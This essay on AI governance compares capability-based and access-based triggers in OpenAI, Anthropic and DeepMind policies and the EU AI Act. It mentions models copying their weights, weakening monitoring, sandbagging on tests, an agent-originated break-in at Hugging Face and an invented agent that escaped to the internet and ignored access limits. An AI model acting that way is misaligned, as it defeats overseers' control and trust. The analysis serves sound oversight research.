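OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Each copy of the model may have the widest access during internal deployment. However, the model's opportunity to do harm also increases at each stage because more people use it and more copies run.

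Suppose a company has a new model that is good at programming. A customer might let it edit a shop's website. Months earlier, an employee of the company might have let it edit the software that trains the next model, run experiments on thousands of processors and read the company's security plans. If the model tried to copy its own weights, weaken the monitoring or influence how its successor turned out, the employee's access would give it everything it needed, while the customer's would give it almost nothing.

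Companies have good commercial reasons to allow this, as Anthropic's tens of thousands of internal agents show. Employees also don't have to wait for the safeguards that a public release requires. Some internal access is necessary for safety, because testers can't measure a model's hacking skill if it refuses to hack.

A company can therefore believe it is still in the study window when it has already given a model considerable power. On the chart of capability and access, the company would have moved the model upwards before any customer saw it. OpenAI seems to recognise the danger, since its September pause covered internal use as well as training.

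Keeping a model inside the company also reduces what people can learn from it. Barak's optimism depends partly on real-world use exposing failures that laboratory tests miss, and he agrees that it would be risky if one company had no competitors and used its models only internally. Few people would then see the failures, and most of those people would work for the company that benefited from continuing to use the models.

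A developer could gain more time to study its newest model before the model holds power by giving it less access inside the company than older models have, and widening that access only as test results and outside reviews justified it. In the meantime, the developer would have to do much of its research with the older models, giving up some of the speed it built the new one to gain.

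## What company policies and laws measure

Any rule that restricts an AI system needs a trigger, a fact about the system that makes the rule apply. The trigger could be a score on a hacking test, the computing power used in training, or a decision to connect the system to something new. AI companies mostly use capability, and European Union law starts with training compute. Both also take access into account, but usually at a later step.

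### Company thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches High for hacking if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal.

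A model at the Critical level isn't necessarily in the critical regime. OpenAI's thresholds concern severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Humanity could recover from many disasters of that size.

The Critical level is close to a measure of absolute capability, because it covers what a model could do with tools it may not have. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level and described what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". Disconnecting Astra from the internet would not lower its level.

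Capability determines how much protection OpenAI requires for a model, and restricting access is one way to provide it. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated High for hacking skill also needs them before large-scale use inside the company. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards. One safeguard it accepts is a design that leaves the model without the output channels or permissions to do harm. OpenAI also requires a new review when it significantly changes how it deploys a model, for instance by publishing the weights.

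The framework is weaker on the skills a system could use to widen its own access. OpenAI tracks hacking but handles persuasion under other policies. It only researches self-replication, because it considers the threat models too immature for a formal threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, calls the High threshold for hacking vague and objects that AI could help human hackers enormously before it automated their work. It also says the Critical threshold sounds extremely high. Astra reached the Critical threshold less than 17 months after OpenAI published it.

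Anthropic's policy started from similar thresholds. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the first version matched capability levels to safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, relies on a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and "Risk Reports", and has an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic says that since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers.

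In a report, a company can weigh a model's capability, access and safeguards together, which it can't do with a single threshold. But outsiders can more easily tell whether a company has ignored a threshold than whether it has misjudged the overall risk.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, uses "Critical Capability Levels". When a model's test results reach an alert threshold, internal councils review and approve the company's response, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the three companies' policies. DeepMind checks its safeguards before releasing a model that has reached one of these levels. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also checks them before large-scale internal use. One of DeepMind's levels covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI's framework leaves out.

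| Company | Main trigger | Coverage of training | Coverage of internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capability, plus a new review after a significant change in deployment | Security controls at High, and further safeguards or a halt at Critical | Significant new agents, and large-scale use of models with High hacking skill |
| Anthropic | An overall judgement of risk | Has begun assessing the risks of training | Has begun assessing the risks of internal use |
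| Google DeepMind | Capability, with safeguards checked before deployment | Tests during development and protection of the weights | Large-scale use of models that could speed up AI research |

### Rules for training runs and internal use

The attack on Hugging Face came from a test inside OpenAI. The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It monitors every use of Astra that involves tools.

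This trigger depends on both the model's capability and the power it is given. A much weaker model with a command line doesn't meet it, and neither does Sol without tools. One reason to limit monitoring this way is that it takes extra compute, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of the compute used by the work it covers. If a quarter of a company's computing met both conditions, monitoring would add about 5% to the total.

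OpenAI also introduced what it described in September as "a mandatory alignment-evaluation gate before broader internal deployment" for Astra. Under this rule, wider access triggers a test of the model's propensities. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said that it could not rule out Critical hacking skill in Astra. On 18 August, it announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

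#### Safety cases

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, regardless of the model's capability score. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers already write safety cases in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls them an aspiration for AI because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

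For a training run, the developer can at least describe the context, including the sandbox, the tools and every service the model can contact. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends using partly trained versions of the same model to attack all of these. These attacks come close to directly measuring what the model can reach. OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and to keep tamper-proof records of the agents' actions.

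Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If three managers each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one would spot it would be 87.5%. But they would read the same document and work for the same company, so they would often miss the same flaws.

OpenAI also proposes that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because staff investigated the alert of 27 June and advised that the run could continue. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a model that passed would need separate checks before employees or customers used it.

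#### Waiting periods

On 30 November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for American legislation. One would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future models, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law.

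His other proposals include risk assessments before training and internal use, and a power to block training or deployment if capability passes set limits and safeguards have not improved to match. The waiting period would allow time to study the model before the developer's own staff start using it. But it would help only if people used that time to test the model and the company kept it away from other powerful work in the meantime.

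### The European Union's criteria

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law defines by comparison with the most advanced models. Regulators presume that a model has them if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception.

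A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would therefore take

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

just over the threshold. The developer can do this calculation before training starts, when there is no model to test. It can't easily hide a weak spot in the result either, as it could by choosing a convenient hacking test.

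However, training compute is a poor guide to what a finished model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on one test ranged from 13% to 98% with different scaffolding, though its training compute was the same. A model below the threshold can also catch up with larger models by other means. If a model trained with 10²⁴ operations got a compute-equivalent gain of 20 from better tools, it would perform some tasks like a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

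The European Commission can also place a model in the class by its own decision, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Some criteria concern how the model was made, such as its number of parameters, training data and compute. Others concern what it can do and how people use it, such as its autonomy, the tools it can access and its number of registered users. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

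Counting users measures opportunity better than it measures affordances. A model that ten thousand law firms use to summarise contracts would meet the presumption, while a model that runs a national grid for one electricity company would have a single user. Another part of the Act partly fills this gap by classing certain uses as high-risk, including safety components in the supply of electricity. Those rules could apply to the grid model even if its training took little compute.

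The laboratory model presents the opposite problem, because its developer hasn't put it on the market. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with European and Californian law, applies its risk procedures to models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. An unreleased research model, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, would at most fall under the provision for internal deployment.

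#### The Code of Practice

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter divides the sources of systemic risk into capabilities, propensities, and a third group of affordances and other conditions. Hacking skill is a capability, while a tendency to seek power or collude with other systems is a propensity. Affordances include tools, computing power and control of physical systems such as critical infrastructure.

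The other conditions include the amount of human oversight, the number of users, how easily someone could steal the model, and the balance between attackers and defenders. A developer who follows the Code therefore has to consider most of what the three views disagree about, without first deciding which view is right. The developer can also schedule lighter evaluations for when training compute, user access or affordances reach a chosen point.

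The categories can overlap, because a test score depends on both the model's skill and the tools it was given. The Code helps developers notice a source of risk, but it gives no formula for deciding whether a safer propensity makes up for wider access.

### Capability triggers or access triggers?

The best argument for capability triggers is that they apply even if nobody knows what a system can reach. If a model is good enough at hacking to require strict isolation, the requirement applies even if its developer believes the model is already offline. Anthropic believed its test environments had no internet connection, and a rule based on that belief would have required too little isolation. A developer can also test capability before release and keep treating the model as dangerous if somebody steals it.

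Capability triggers depend on finding the capability. Test scores change with tools and budget, so OpenAI treats each result as a lower bound on what the model can do. To account for models that deliberately perform badly, its framework also uses a conservative upper estimate of what they might really score.

A law could go further and ban a capability. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban "AI too powerful for humans to control". The bill follows the capability view, since no restriction on access would make such a system legal. But inspectors would need a test that identified uncontrollable systems before people lost control of them.

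Access triggers avoid burdening harmless uses. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same capable model, and a safety review costs $5,000 per company. Of these companies, 9,900 use the model only to summarise documents, without tools. Reviewing every company would cost $50 million, but reviewing only the 100 that give the model tools would cost $500,000. Access triggers also apply to a mediocre system in a vital job, which a capability threshold would miss.

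The saving depends on the other 9,900 companies continuing to run the model without tools. If one in a thousand later connected it to internal systems and told nobody, about ten companies would be running it with tools and no review. Users of programs like OpenClaw can give a model more access in minutes, and its developer may never find out.

### Auditing each new affordance

Sharkey and colleagues propose an audit before every expansion of a system's affordances. Before a system received a new tool, was connected to the internet or was released to more users, auditors would ask what the change would let it do and what else it could reach. A model that passed an audit when it could only answer questions would need another before it was given a command line.

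The auditors would have to examine the new affordance together with all the existing ones, since two affordances that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. Ten optional tools make 1,024 possible sets, and nobody could audit every set separately for every customer. Auditors could approve a set of tools and all its subsets once for many customers, provided that removing a tool never removed a safeguard.

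OpenAI's framework requires reviews only for "significant" changes. This is practical, but a company could make twenty small changes, none of them significant, and end up with a system very different from the one it reviewed. Comparing each new version with the last reviewed version, rather than with the previous day's, would prevent this.

Audits of new affordances also miss the change if a customer switches to a stronger model with the same access. They miss it too if the system gains access by itself, because nobody has proposed an expansion for auditors to examine. Sharkey and colleagues therefore also want audits during training, when capability grows.

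### What a rule using both variables would record

A combined rule could use the procedure for calculating reach. Let A be the affordances people have granted, c the system's capability, and R(A, c) everything it could reach from there. If D is a list of affordances that no system may have without special approval, such as control of a power grid or of its own monitoring, the rule requires a review whenever

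R(A, c) includes anything in D.

Adding a tool changes A and upgrading the model changes c, so either could trigger a review. Nobody can calculate R exactly, but a developer can estimate it by telling the model to look for a way out under close supervision, as OpenAI did during its September pause. To apply the rule, an inspector would need a record like this one for an invented programming agent:

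| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Capability, with the tools and budget used in the test | Completed a simulated network attack in 4 of 10 attempts, with a command line and 50 million tokens |
| Granted affordances | A command line, one code repository and an internal service for installing software |
| Affordances it reached in tests | The internet, through the software service |
| Permissions, and what enforces them | May not change live systems; a software lock enforces this |
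| Autonomy | Works for up to six hours without approval |
| Opportunity | 300 copies, which can exchange files |
| Observed propensities | Ignored a limit on its access in 2 of 500 tests |
| Monitoring and response | An automated monitor can pause any copy, and an engineer is always on duty |
| Changes since the last audit | A newer model, with the same tools |

The list of granted affordances would look harmless on its own because it doesn't include the internet. The test of what the agent could reach reveals the problem, and the last row shows that a new model could have caused the same problem without any change in access.

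The row on monitoring matters because the danger can rise even if the system doesn't change, for instance if the company dismisses the engineer. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". To apply such a limit, a regulator would have to measure both the AI's capability and people's defences, and measure them again as either changed.
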